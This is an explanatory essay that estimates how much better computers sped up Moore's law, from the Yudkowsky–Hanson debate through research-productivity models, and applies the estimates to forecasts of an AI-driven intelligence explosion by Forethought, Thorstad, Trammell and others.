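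Better design can raise density by packing transistors closer together, as it did in the industry's early years. Chipmakers still redesign the standard cells for each node to make them more compact, so software that helps design those cells contributes directly to Moore's law. OpenAI's models worked one level higher, on the RTL that synthesis software uses to choose cells.

Faster chip design also depends on a node that already works. TSMC had been making 3 nm chips in volume since 2022, so Jalapeño's designers could build on a mature process. Even if they had finished their RTL in a week, they would have had to wait until 2025 for volume production at 2 nm.

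## How much better chips sped up chip progress

Engineers need computers to design and print chips, but that does not tell us how much improvements in those computers sped up Moore's law. Yudkowsky (2008) explored this question with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could not learn how to build them.

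### Yudkowsky's answer and Hanson's objection

Tim Tyler, a commenter, argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing this to a person who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. Past earnings have raised future ones, but cumulative earnings still grow linearly, now by $100,500 a year. They grow exponentially only if the person keeps reinvesting the interest. One could distinguish the two cases by giving the person an extra $10,000 and seeing whether later earnings grow differently. The equivalent test for Moore's law is to change the engineers' computers and see whether later chip progress changes.

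His guess was "not all that much happens". If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, engineers using old computers might take 19 months and those using future ones might take 17. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, so a shortage of computing probably wasn't holding its engineers back. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

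Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprint their exchange about the post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop of things that help each other grow. In the first sense, nobody can call a process recursive without first showing that it accelerates. Moore's law may well be recursive in the second sense, but such loops often don't accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a third thing, a change in the equation from a process that depends on time, y = F(t), to one whose growth rate depends on its own output, dy/dt = F(y).

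Hanson pointed out that the Intel example contained no such equation. Yudkowsky then said that if changing Intel's computers would slow or speed its progress tremendously, the loop could explain why Moore's law was exponential. If the effect would be small, something else had to explain it, such as Intel spending exactly what each generation required. Hanson still did not know how large an effect would count as "tremendous." His complaint is fair, and answering it requires an estimate of how strong the loop was.

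Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about a real attempt to build a self-reinforcing loop. Douglas Engelbart led a team that developed computer tools partly to help itself develop better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that each improvement had sped up the team too little to bring about the next. Both explanations are consistent with the tools having helped the team improve them, but only weakly.

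### Jed's account of work at Intel

A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, responded to Yudkowsky's invitation in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Jed wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, that the relationship was probably close to linear, and that the effect was not small.

Jed's first example was circuit simulation. Engineers simulate the physics of a circuit to find the slowest signal paths, which limit the chip's speed. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin, and computing power usually limits how good the simulation can be. The second example was software that a colleague wrote for a scanning electron microscope, whose beam responds to the electric charges in a working chip. The colleague used it to observe a chip as it ran, and found the source of serious manufacturing problems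 that nobody had been able to diagnose.

When Yudkowsky asked for a rough number, Jed was moderately sure that the time needed to design a chip would scale closely with computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing it takes many physical experiments that faster computers would not shorten. Jed had never designed a process, and to be deliberately cautious he assumed that computing had no effect on process development.

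Intel would have had little use for hundreds of times as many similar chips. Jed expected it to try more radical designs instead, such as chips that keep more of their circuits busy, since only about a tenth of the devices switched in each clock cycle. With hundreds of times less computing, Intel would have left wider safety margins, released new designs less often and moved to multiple cores much sooner.

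Jed's account contradicts Yudkowsky on chip design, but less clearly on Moore's law in its strict sense. If old computers delay chip design but not manufacturing, fabs can still double the number of transistors on a chip every two years, though those transistors will do less. But Jed's assumption about manufacturing understates the effect of old computers. Fabs depend on computational lithography, and the problems that Jed's colleague diagnosed with the microscope were problems with the manufacturing process.

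Jed also said that Intel could not generally make up for slow processors by buying more of them, because few people could write software that ran well on many at once. If that had been a hard limit, Moore's law should have faltered when clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, but it continued for about another decade. When another participant raised the stalled processor speeds, Jed replied that programmers had learned to spread well-structured calculations over dozens of cores with almost no loss. But a company whose software can use many processors can buy more computing today instead of waiting for better chips, so the limit is mostly cost.

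### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky contrasted Intel with an imaginary case in which better chips speed up chip progress very strongly. The engineers and everyone else, including customers and investors, are software running on the chips the engineers design, and robots and sensors speed up at the same rate. Each improvement in chips lets the engineers think faster, so they get more work done in a calendar year.

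Let t be calendar time and y the amount of time the engineers have experienced. For human engineers the two are the same, and computer speed s grows as e<sup>t</sup>. Yudkowsky assumes that progress really depends on the time engineers experience, so that s = e<sup>y</sup>. If they run on their own chips, experienced time passes at the speed of those chips:

dy/dt = s = e<sup>y</sup>

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the starting point determines the constant C. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity.

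*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the same argument in months. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Here the engineers work at a fixed speed until each doubling is complete. In the equation they speed up continuously, so the limit comes after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26.

In the sealed-box test, chips from six doublings ahead would now let the engineers work 64 times faster, and progress per calendar year would rise 64-fold. A problem that took ten years of work to solve would hold the industry up for about eight weeks.

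In Yudkowsky's scenario the whole economy runs on the chips, so the growth in hiring and spending behind Moore's law speeds up too. A fixed team of engineers would accelerate less, because rising difficulty would offset part of its gain in speed.

By 2013 Yudkowsky regarded the numbers as unrealistic, and concluded from them only that faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He also discussed whether slow equipment would hold fast thinkers back. Most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which he took as a sign that people limit the pace of most research. Leading fabs run day and night, so by the same reasoning, equipment limits at least part of chip research.

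### The size of the loop

A simple model can replace "tremendous" and "fractional" with a number. It is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that effective research input is

E = L<sup>1−f</sup> C<sup>f</sup>

where L is the number of researchers and C is now the amount of computing they use. The exponent f is the computing share, the percentage rise in effective input from 1% more computing. If f is 10%, doubling the computing raises effective input by about 7%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 87%.

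Suppose that companies raise their spending on both by 7% a year relative to wages, which is how fast research effort grew between 1971 and 2014. Suppose also that a given amount of money buys 35% more computing each year, in line with Moore's law. The number of researchers then grows by 7% a year and the amount of computing by 42%, so effective input grows at

(1 − f) × 7% + f × 42% = 7% + f × 35%

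With λ = 1, growth stays at 35% a year only if effective input rises at β times 35%. Setting the two equal and dividing by 35% gives

β = 0.2 + f

The β of 0.2 from Bloom and colleagues' data treats spending as the only research input. If better computers were also helping, chip research must have been getting harder faster than that figure suggests. The returns to research, r, then fall from 5 to 4 if f is 5%, to 3.3 if it is 10%, and to 2.5 if it is 20%.

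The table shows how much of the growth in effective input came from better chips. It also shows what would have happened if companies had kept raising their spending on research computers but the chips in them had never improved.

| Computing share (f) | β | Growth in effective input due to better chips | Long-run doubling time with frozen research chips | Rise in transistors per chip, 1971–2014, with frozen research chips |
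|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | None | 2.0 years | 3.4 million-fold |
| 5% | 0.25 | 20% | 2.5 years | 400,000-fold |
| 10% | 0.30 | 33% | 3.0 years | 83,000-fold |
| 20% | 0.40 | 50% | 4.0 years | 10,000-fold |

The slowdown would have been gradual. With f at 10%, the number of transistors would have risen 22-fold in the first ten years instead of 33-fold, and the doubling time would have reached about 2.5 years.

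Freezing research spending in 1971 would have limited the rise to 1,000-fold, as calculated earlier, whatever the value of f. That is a smaller rise than in any row of the table, even the last, where better chips and rising spending contribute equally to the growth in effective input. The rise is smaller because lower spending also slows the improvement of the chips that researchers use, so those chips do less to speed up further research.

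Yudkowsky's test differs slightly because it gives the engineers ten-year-old computers. At 35% a year, those computers do about a thirty-third as much work for the same money. The doubling time would immediately rise from 2.0 years to 2.4, 2.8 or 4.0 years for the three values of f. Yudkowsky's guess of one extra month in 18 corresponds to an f of 1 to 2%.

If the engineers always had to use ten-year-old computers, growth would eventually return to 35% a year, because the ten-year-old computers available to them would keep getting better. But the industry would stay 2.5 years behind where it would otherwise have been if f is 5%, five years behind if it is 10%, and ten years behind if it is 20%.

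The immediate doubling times and the rises in transistor counts given here assume that λ is 1. A lower λ would change them, but not the shares, the long-run doubling times or these permanent delays, because β falls in the same proportion. With λ = 0.75 and f = 10%, ten-year-old computers would at first lengthen the doubling time to 2.6 years instead of 2.8. The contribution of better chips also depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The speed of Intel's desktop processors grew by about 17% a year between 2005 and 2016. If computing per dollar grew at that rate and f was 10%, better chips supplied about 20% of the growth in effective input instead of 33%.

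### What chipmakers spend on computing

Research budgets offer a way to estimate f. If an extra dollar spent on computing brings more progress than an extra dollar spent on salaries, a company should move money into computing until an extra dollar brings the same progress in either. In this model, that happens when computing takes up a share f of the research budget.

Chip companies have spent about 14% of their research budgets on design software for more than 25 years, according to SemiWiki. The share rose to that level in the 1980s, when companies cut other research costs, such as labour, to pay for the software. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, estimate that the share is now 9 to 12%, or 12 to 15% including the ready-made circuit blocks that the same vendors license. The lower range is the better guide to f, because a licensed block mainly saves engineers from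 repeating someone else's work.

The share of research spending that goes to design software can vary a good deal between companies. According to DQ India, Intel bought more than $700 million of design software in 2022. That was about 4% of the roughly $17.5 billion it spent on research that year. The $700 million excludes any software Intel wrote itself.

Software spending is an imperfect proxy for computing. The figures are too high in that much of the price pays for the vendors' programmers, whose work would still be useful on older chips. But they also exclude the servers that run the software. The servers for correcting masks cost about $200 million a year, equal to roughly 2% of a research budget the size of TSMC's, although fabs also use them for ordinary production.

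Budgets also leave out help that chip companies get for free. In the 2008 discussion, Tyler conceded that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on Intel's own productivity, but argued that they helped people worldwide write software and put useful material online, some of which Intel's engineers then used. This would make f larger than any estimate based on shares of spending, though nobody has measured how much larger.

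A reasonable range for f is about 5 to 15%, which would mean that better chips supplied 20 to 43% of the growth in effective research input. For transistor counts alone, the lower half of the range for f is more plausible, because most design software affects what a chip can do more than how finely a fab can print it.

The steadiness of the 14% share supports the model somewhat, since computing became vastly cheaper over those decades and in the model the share stays at f however cheap computing gets. But Kundojjala and colleagues report that spending on design tools is now growing by 13% a year and spending on chip research by only 7%, a gap that widened after 2018. Computing could have become more important to research. The gap could also reflect the tool vendors' power to raise prices, since their contracts typically include increases of 3 to 7% a year and more than 95% of customers stay.

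### When a tool is indispensable

Computing's share of spending indicates roughly how much a little more computing would add, but is much less useful for estimating what engineers would lose if most of their computing disappeared. Kundojjala and colleagues write that manual design became impossible at the 65 nm node, and a layout at 3 nm has to satisfy more than 25,000 design rules. Adding engineers would not make it possible to check all of these rules by hand.

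Suppose a project takes ten months, with nine months of engineers' work followed by one month of computing, and neither can replace the other. The table compares this project with the model above at an f of 10%.

| Speed of the computers | Model with f = 10% | Separate stages |
|---|---|---|
| 33 times slower | 14 months | 42 months |
| Unchanged | 10 months | 10 months |
| 33 times faster | 7 months | 9 months |

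If the stages are separate, relying on old computers would slow progress severely, but future ones would barely speed it up. In the 2008 dispute, one commenter insisted that engineers could not have simulated the newest chips on 1998 hardware, while Yudkowsky thought Intel would have used clusters of old machines. On this view, the commenter could be right about old computers even if Yudkowsky was right that future ones would make little difference.

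Real chip design probably lies between the two columns. Checking that a design works takes 60 to 70% of design time, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and a flagship AI chip needs six to twelve months of continuous testing on special hardware that imitates the chip. Engineers can shorten some of this checking by buying more machines or reusing blocks they have already checked.

The computing stage also lengthens again as chips become more complex. Jed observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. As with mask correction, much of the improvement in computers was used to handle the added complexity. If the chips used for research had stopped improving, this stage would have taken longer with every new generation, so the doubling times of 2.5 to 4.0 years in the earlier table could be too short.

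### Why the loop fell short of acceleration

Even without a precise value for f, the record shows that the technological loop was too weak to make growth accelerate. After each 1% improvement in chips, keeping up the pace took (0.2 + f)% more effective research input. The better chips supplied f%, and higher spending had to supply the other 0.2%, so growth would have slowed on a constant budget.

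The conclusion does not depend on these exact figures. If the loop had been right at the threshold, a constant research budget would have kept growth steady, and adding researchers every year would have made it speed up. The industry added researchers for more than four decades and growth did not speed up, so the loop must have been below the threshold. The ratio of f to β, shown as a percentage in the third column of the earlier table, measures how close it came. At an f of 10%, better chips supplied a third of what a self-sustaining loop would have needed.

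This reasoning assumes that the extra researchers contributed something. If companies wasted much of the added money, the loop was closer to the threshold than these figures suggest, but it could have reached the threshold only if the extra researchers achieved nothing. Discoveries from outside the industry would put the loop farther from the threshold, because any progress they contributed did not come from the loop.

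Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to stay on the expected path as the difficulty rose unevenly, in which case the loop could have been stronger in some years than in others. But if better tools alone could have maintained the pace, chipmakers would not have needed to expand their research 18-fold. Better chips did help pay for that expansion by raising sales, so the technological and economic loops together came closer to the threshold than the technological loop alone.

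## What the chip record implies for automated research

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses Moore's law as evidence that self-improving AI would slow down. The hypothesis he attacks holds that AI systems able to improve themselves will do so at an accelerating rate, until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. Part of his case is an argument about research productivity, which runs roughly as follows:

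1. In nearly every field, research productivity falls once researchers have made the easier discoveries.
2. Improving AI is unlikely to be an exception. AI depends on chips, and research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.
3. Giving the work to AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.
4. Even a slow fall in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement, so the growth of machine intelligence should slow.

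Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Besides chips, he cites drug research, where each billion dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Those figures adjust spending for inflation but not for wages, which exaggerates the fall, but by far less than a factor of 40. In farming, rich countries' research spending rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields fell by 15%.

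The evidence for falling research productivity is strong, and Thorstad is mostly right that new researchers would face the same problem. He allows that AI systems could master a large body of knowledge more easily than people, which would remove one cause of the decline. But his conclusion that growth should slow doesn't follow, because he considers only how much each researcher achieves and not how many researchers there are.

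### Falling productivity with a growing workforce

Suppose a technology does all the research on itself, so that the number of researchers rises in proportion to its level. The table uses the β values from Bloom and colleagues' comparison, with λ = 1, and covers each technology until its research productivity halves.

| Technology | Improvement that halves research productivity | Researchers by then | Growth rate by then |
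|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (β = 0.2) | 32-fold | 32 times as many | 16 times as high |
| Listed companies, by sales (β = 1.1) | 88% | 1.9 times as many | 0.94 times as high |
| American economy (β = 3.1) | 25% | 1.25 times as many | 0.62 times as high |
| Corn (β = 7.2) | 10% | 1.1 times as many | 0.55 times as high |

Research productivity halves in every row, but growth in chips speeds up 16-fold while growth in corn yields falls by nearly half. Whether growth accelerates depends on r, which is 5 for chips and well below 1 for corn.

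Thorstad also discusses Moore's law in his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines the speed of AI progress as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement takes. He supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he calls roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances. On that assumption, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the system supplies the effort itself.

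Thorstad objects that the research effort behind chips rose 18-fold, which is correct. He infers that recalcitrance increased, but that is true only if we measure progress in percentage gains. Under Bostrom's definition, which in effect counts every added transistor equally, recalcitrance fell about 190,000-fold. It would have fallen 3.4 million-fold if the same progress had been made with constant effort. Accounting for the rise in effort raises β in the law of motion from 0 to 0.2. From the same starting rate, a technology that did its own research would then take a quarter longer to reach infinity in the equation, but its growth would still accelerate.

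Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power, and this objection is harder to answer. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and co-authors that extends Felten's point about chess to Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

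The effect on research, though, depends on how much more work the extra computing can do. Twice as much computing can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if the copies are no more intelligent. The link between computing and research could also be very weak, because with r = 5 the chip loop sustains itself if research input only doubles each time chips improve 32-fold.

Thorstad still has a good case for demanding evidence, because the hypothesis requires r to stay above 1 through several orders of magnitude of progress. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the earlier abstract but "undersupported" in the journal version (2024). Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author replied to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. Their conclusion that the hypothesis "continues to demand serious attention" is also fairly modest.

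### The condition for explosive growth

AI progress depends on both software and hardware, and on the money to buy hardware. The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues on technological and economic loops combines all of these. It models three kinds of research, on AI software (S), computing hardware (H) and the technology of the rest of the economy (A), alongside the production of goods and services (Y). Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if

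f<sub>Y</sub> + f<sub>S</sub>r<sub>S</sub> + f<sub>H</sub>r<sub>H</sub> + f<sub>A</sub>r<sub>A</sub>/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of its sector's tasks that AI does, and each r is the returns to research in that sector. The parameter α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so labour's share is 1 − α.

Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, the effective research input rises by 0.2%. With r<sub>H</sub> = 5, hardware then improves by 1%, and the same money buys 1% more AI labour. Better software also gets more AI labour out of each chip, and higher output pays for more chips. The left side of the condition adds up these contributions. If the total is above 1, each 1% rise in AI labour eventually leads to a further rise of more than 1%, and growth accelerates.

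The last term has a divisor because better technology raises output in two ways. It makes existing workers and machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines.

Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. The hardware figure comes from the record of Moore's law, and 0.32 is the inverse of 3.1, the American economy's β. If capital receives about a third of income, the last term is about 0.48 times f<sub>A</sub>. The table shows how much AI would have to do for the total to reach 1.

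| Where AI does the work | Total, if AI does a share f of the tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | about 1f | about 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 1f | 100% |
| Research for the rest of the economy only | 0.48f | Out of reach |
| All four equally | about 7.5f | 13% |

Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total in the last row, so the 13% threshold depends largely on Moore's law. If r for hardware were 2.6, as Intel's costs for 2002 to 2014 imply, the threshold would be about 20% for all four sectors and 38% for hardware alone.

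*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues wrote for general readers, puts the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in goods production. The values above give a ratio of five, and ten is about right for a task in research for the rest of the economy.

Automation speeds up growth well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would have to do 8% of all tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate. At 8% the total is about 0.6, so an initial 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a combined rise of 2.5%, including the initial 1%. As the total approaches 1, this sum grows without limit.

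The paper also simulates an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The total is then about 1.3, and output in the model becomes infinite within six years. If the total were just above the threshold, this could take many decades.

The authors present these results as showing what is possible. Their 13% depends on a formula in which more AI labour can always partly make up for slow progress in tasks that only people can do. If those tasks instead limit overall progress, growth from automation would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. The authors also say that physical limits on building computing capacity will affect whether and how fast explosive growth happens.

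### Why computers have not already crossed the threshold

Drawing chip layouts was surely more than 20% of what engineers did in 1971, and software took over nearly all of it decades ago. A threshold of 20% might therefore seem to imply that chip progress should have exploded long ago.

But an r of 5 already includes the help engineers got from computers. Separating out that help raises β for chips from 0.2 to 0.2 + f, where f is now the computing share. To sustain growth on a constant research budget, computers and AI together need a share equal to β. Computers already supply f, so AI has to add the remaining 0.2.

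The threshold is therefore 20 percentage points of automation beyond f, the share computers already automate, whatever the value of f. The total share needed is 30% if f is 10% and 40% if f is 20%, which leaves 20 points for AI in both cases.

These points are shares of all research inputs, including equipment and materials. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, AI would have to take over a third of that thinking. A task counts in full only if adding more AI labour gets more of the task done. An AI system that saves an engineer an hour a day but needs the engineer to check every step adds much less than the share of keystrokes it produces.

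The relevant measure of hardware is computation per dollar, since that determines how much AI labour a company can afford. Denser chips and better circuit designs, such as OpenAI's for AMD, therefore both count.

The extra share needed is 1 divided by the measured r, so the 20-point threshold depends on the estimate of r. Davidson's estimates of r for graphics processors range from 4.3 to 7.1, which gives thresholds of 14 to 23 points. If progress now takes far more research than it did before 2014, the threshold is higher. The single late Intel node that implied an r of 2 would put it at 50 points.

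### Forethought's estimate for chip technology

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated the strength of the chip loop if AI did all the thinking in chip research. They adjusted the historical r in four steps:

1. They began with an r of about 5, which covers all inputs to hardware research.
2. They assumed that human thinking was 60% of those inputs. If AI multiplies only that part, r falls to about 3.
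3. Cheaper computing lets a company train a better model as well as run more copies of it. They guessed that this roughly doubles the benefit, which raises r to about 6.
4. Returns should decline as researchers use up the easier improvements, so they lowered r to about 4.

They then also allowed for the view of experts who think chips are approaching fundamental limits, and still considered r "comfortably above 1". They roughly estimate a 65% chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate if regulation and other human obstacles did not get in the way. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

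The doubling in the third step is the easiest to question, because nobody has measured how much additional training improves a model's chip research. Without the doubling, r ends at 2. If computers already had a 10% share, the starting point is 3.3 instead of 5, and r ends at about 2.7 with all the steps included. With both changes, r is about 1.3, which is still above the threshold but by a much smaller margin.

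If r were 4, growth would accelerate quickly. Starting from 35% a year with λ = 1, the first doubling would take a year and a half, the third about six months and the fifth about ten weeks. Factories could not keep up with that pace. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows months for factories to adopt a new chip technology and many more to produce a useful stock of chips, though AI might shorten these delays.

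The same essay estimates that chips could still improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. A million-fold is somewhat less than the 3.4 million-fold rise in transistors per chip between 1971 and 2014, although the two figures measure different things.

Forethought considers two other loops. In one, AI improves its own software, and Forethought gives this loop about a 50% chance of producing acceleration on its own. In the other, robots build more chip factories, and Forethought gives this one about an 80% chance, though with delays of years. When loops work together their r values add up, so a combination is more likely to accelerate than any of its loops alone. Forethought puts the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all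 three.

If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 82%. Forethought's lower figure makes sense because some doubts apply to both. For example, extra intelligence might do little for any kind of research if experiments, rather than ideas, limit its pace.

### How software compares

Software matters more in the short run because its loop is faster. A leading model takes about three months to train, and the company can use it to help develop the next one almost immediately. AI is also taking over software research sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That is well short of the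 roughly 100% the condition requires from software alone, and Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold.

Estimates of r are much closer to 1 for software than for chips. Davidson and colleagues' 2025 note lists values from the research group Epoch AI, based on how much less computing a program needs for the same result. They are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for chess and 3.5 for one class of problem-solving programs. Davidson and a co-author arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for better capabilities and limited computing.

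Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research input and measured progress by the fall in computing needed to train a model of a given quality. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, with one running from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

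Ho and Whitfill point out that paper counts are a weak measure of research input. For example, language models borrowed ideas from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the research that produced those ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and research computing since late 2022. Staff grew by about 85% a year and computing by 130%, with continuous compounding. Computing took about two-thirds of the research budget, so total input, weighted by budget share, grew by about 115% a year. Software efficiency grew by about 110% a year, and dividing that by the growth in input gives an r of 0.96.

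Counting only human thinking, rather than all research spending, reduces r for chips from 5 to 3, which is closer to the 1.2 to 1.9 estimated for software. But a similar correction reduces the software estimates proportionally more. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing for experiments stays fixed while AI labour grows, and labour supplies only a third of the research input, r for software falls by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

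### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software progress could become if AI did all the research and computing did not hold it back. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. The calculation has four steps:

1. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, so the growth rate rises as A<sup>λ−β</sup>, or A<sup>0.39</sup>.
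2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine of them take about 17 months.

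By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings are a 512-fold improvement, or less than three orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, so on that estimate it would still be far from those limits.

The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over research. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. But a company could not direct millions of researchers as efficiently as thousands, and the law of motion has never been tested on a change of that size.

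λ is the least reliable number in the calculation. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, although adding people to a field normally leads to some duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 30 months if λ is 0.75.

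A lower r makes a bigger difference. If r is 0.73, the lower end of one of the three intervals, progress slows down even when AI does all the research. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 29% longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r could be higher or lower. Most estimates may be too low because they leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as further training on particular skills or better use of tools. They may also be too high, because computing grew rapidly over the same years and some advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when a developer has a lot of computing to train with. If growth in computing caused 30% of the progress credited to software research, an r of 1.4 would fall to just under 1. An error of the same proportion would lower the figure for chips from 5 to 3.5.

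## Why automated research may not follow the chip record

The r of 5 for chips comes from an industry where people did the research and research effort doubled about once a decade. Spending on wafers and machines rose along with spending on engineers. If AI takes over research, the number of researchers could double much more often, while the supply of wafers, machines and computing they need might not grow as fast.

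### More researchers than a project can use

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, and chipmakers' research effort rose only 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Under the law of motion, progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, it implies that about 110,000 times as many chip engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip in ten minutes. With λ = 0.75, the multiple is about five million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to this with the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's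 productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much research input a field can use at once. Effective input is then the smaller of the input available and the amount researchers can usefully divide among themselves. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of a robot factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing.

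Adding this ceiling to the law of motion gives a rough idea of how fast the ceiling must rise. If each 1% improvement in a technology raises the ceiling by p%, growth accelerates after researchers reach the ceiling only if p is above β/λ, which is 1/r. This threshold is 0.2 for chips, with an r of 5, and 0.7 for AI software, with an r of 1.4. If p equals the threshold, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot keep raising it.

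Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, training runs and experiments include calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more computing allows more experiments side by side but doesn't shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They should find this easier than people do, because copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

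Nobody has measured p, and the chip record is little help. Trammell believes that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them together did. If that was true of chips, the industry never came close to its ceiling, so we can't tell from its data where the ceiling was. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed time and finding the point where extra agents stop helping.

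### Experiments

When chipmakers doubled their research effort, they paid for twice as many test wafers as well as twice as many engineers, whereas AI would multiply only the thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts thinking at 70% of research input, because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. At that share, r for chips falls from 5 to 3.5. Forethought's assumption of 60% gives an r of 3.

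Both figures assume that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by doubling the computing per employee, σ is 1. Enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing when σ is above 1, but below 1 the fixed computing eventually limits research however much labour a company has.

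In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined headcounts, wages, rental prices for graphics processors and estimates of how much computing each company used. They fitted two models to these data and got opposite results.

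The first model measures research computing only by its quantity. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace labour. The estimate of σ is 2.58. The second model measures the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their research money on them, as they would if labour could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is close to zero.

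| Data used | σ when total computing counts | σ when frontier-size experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
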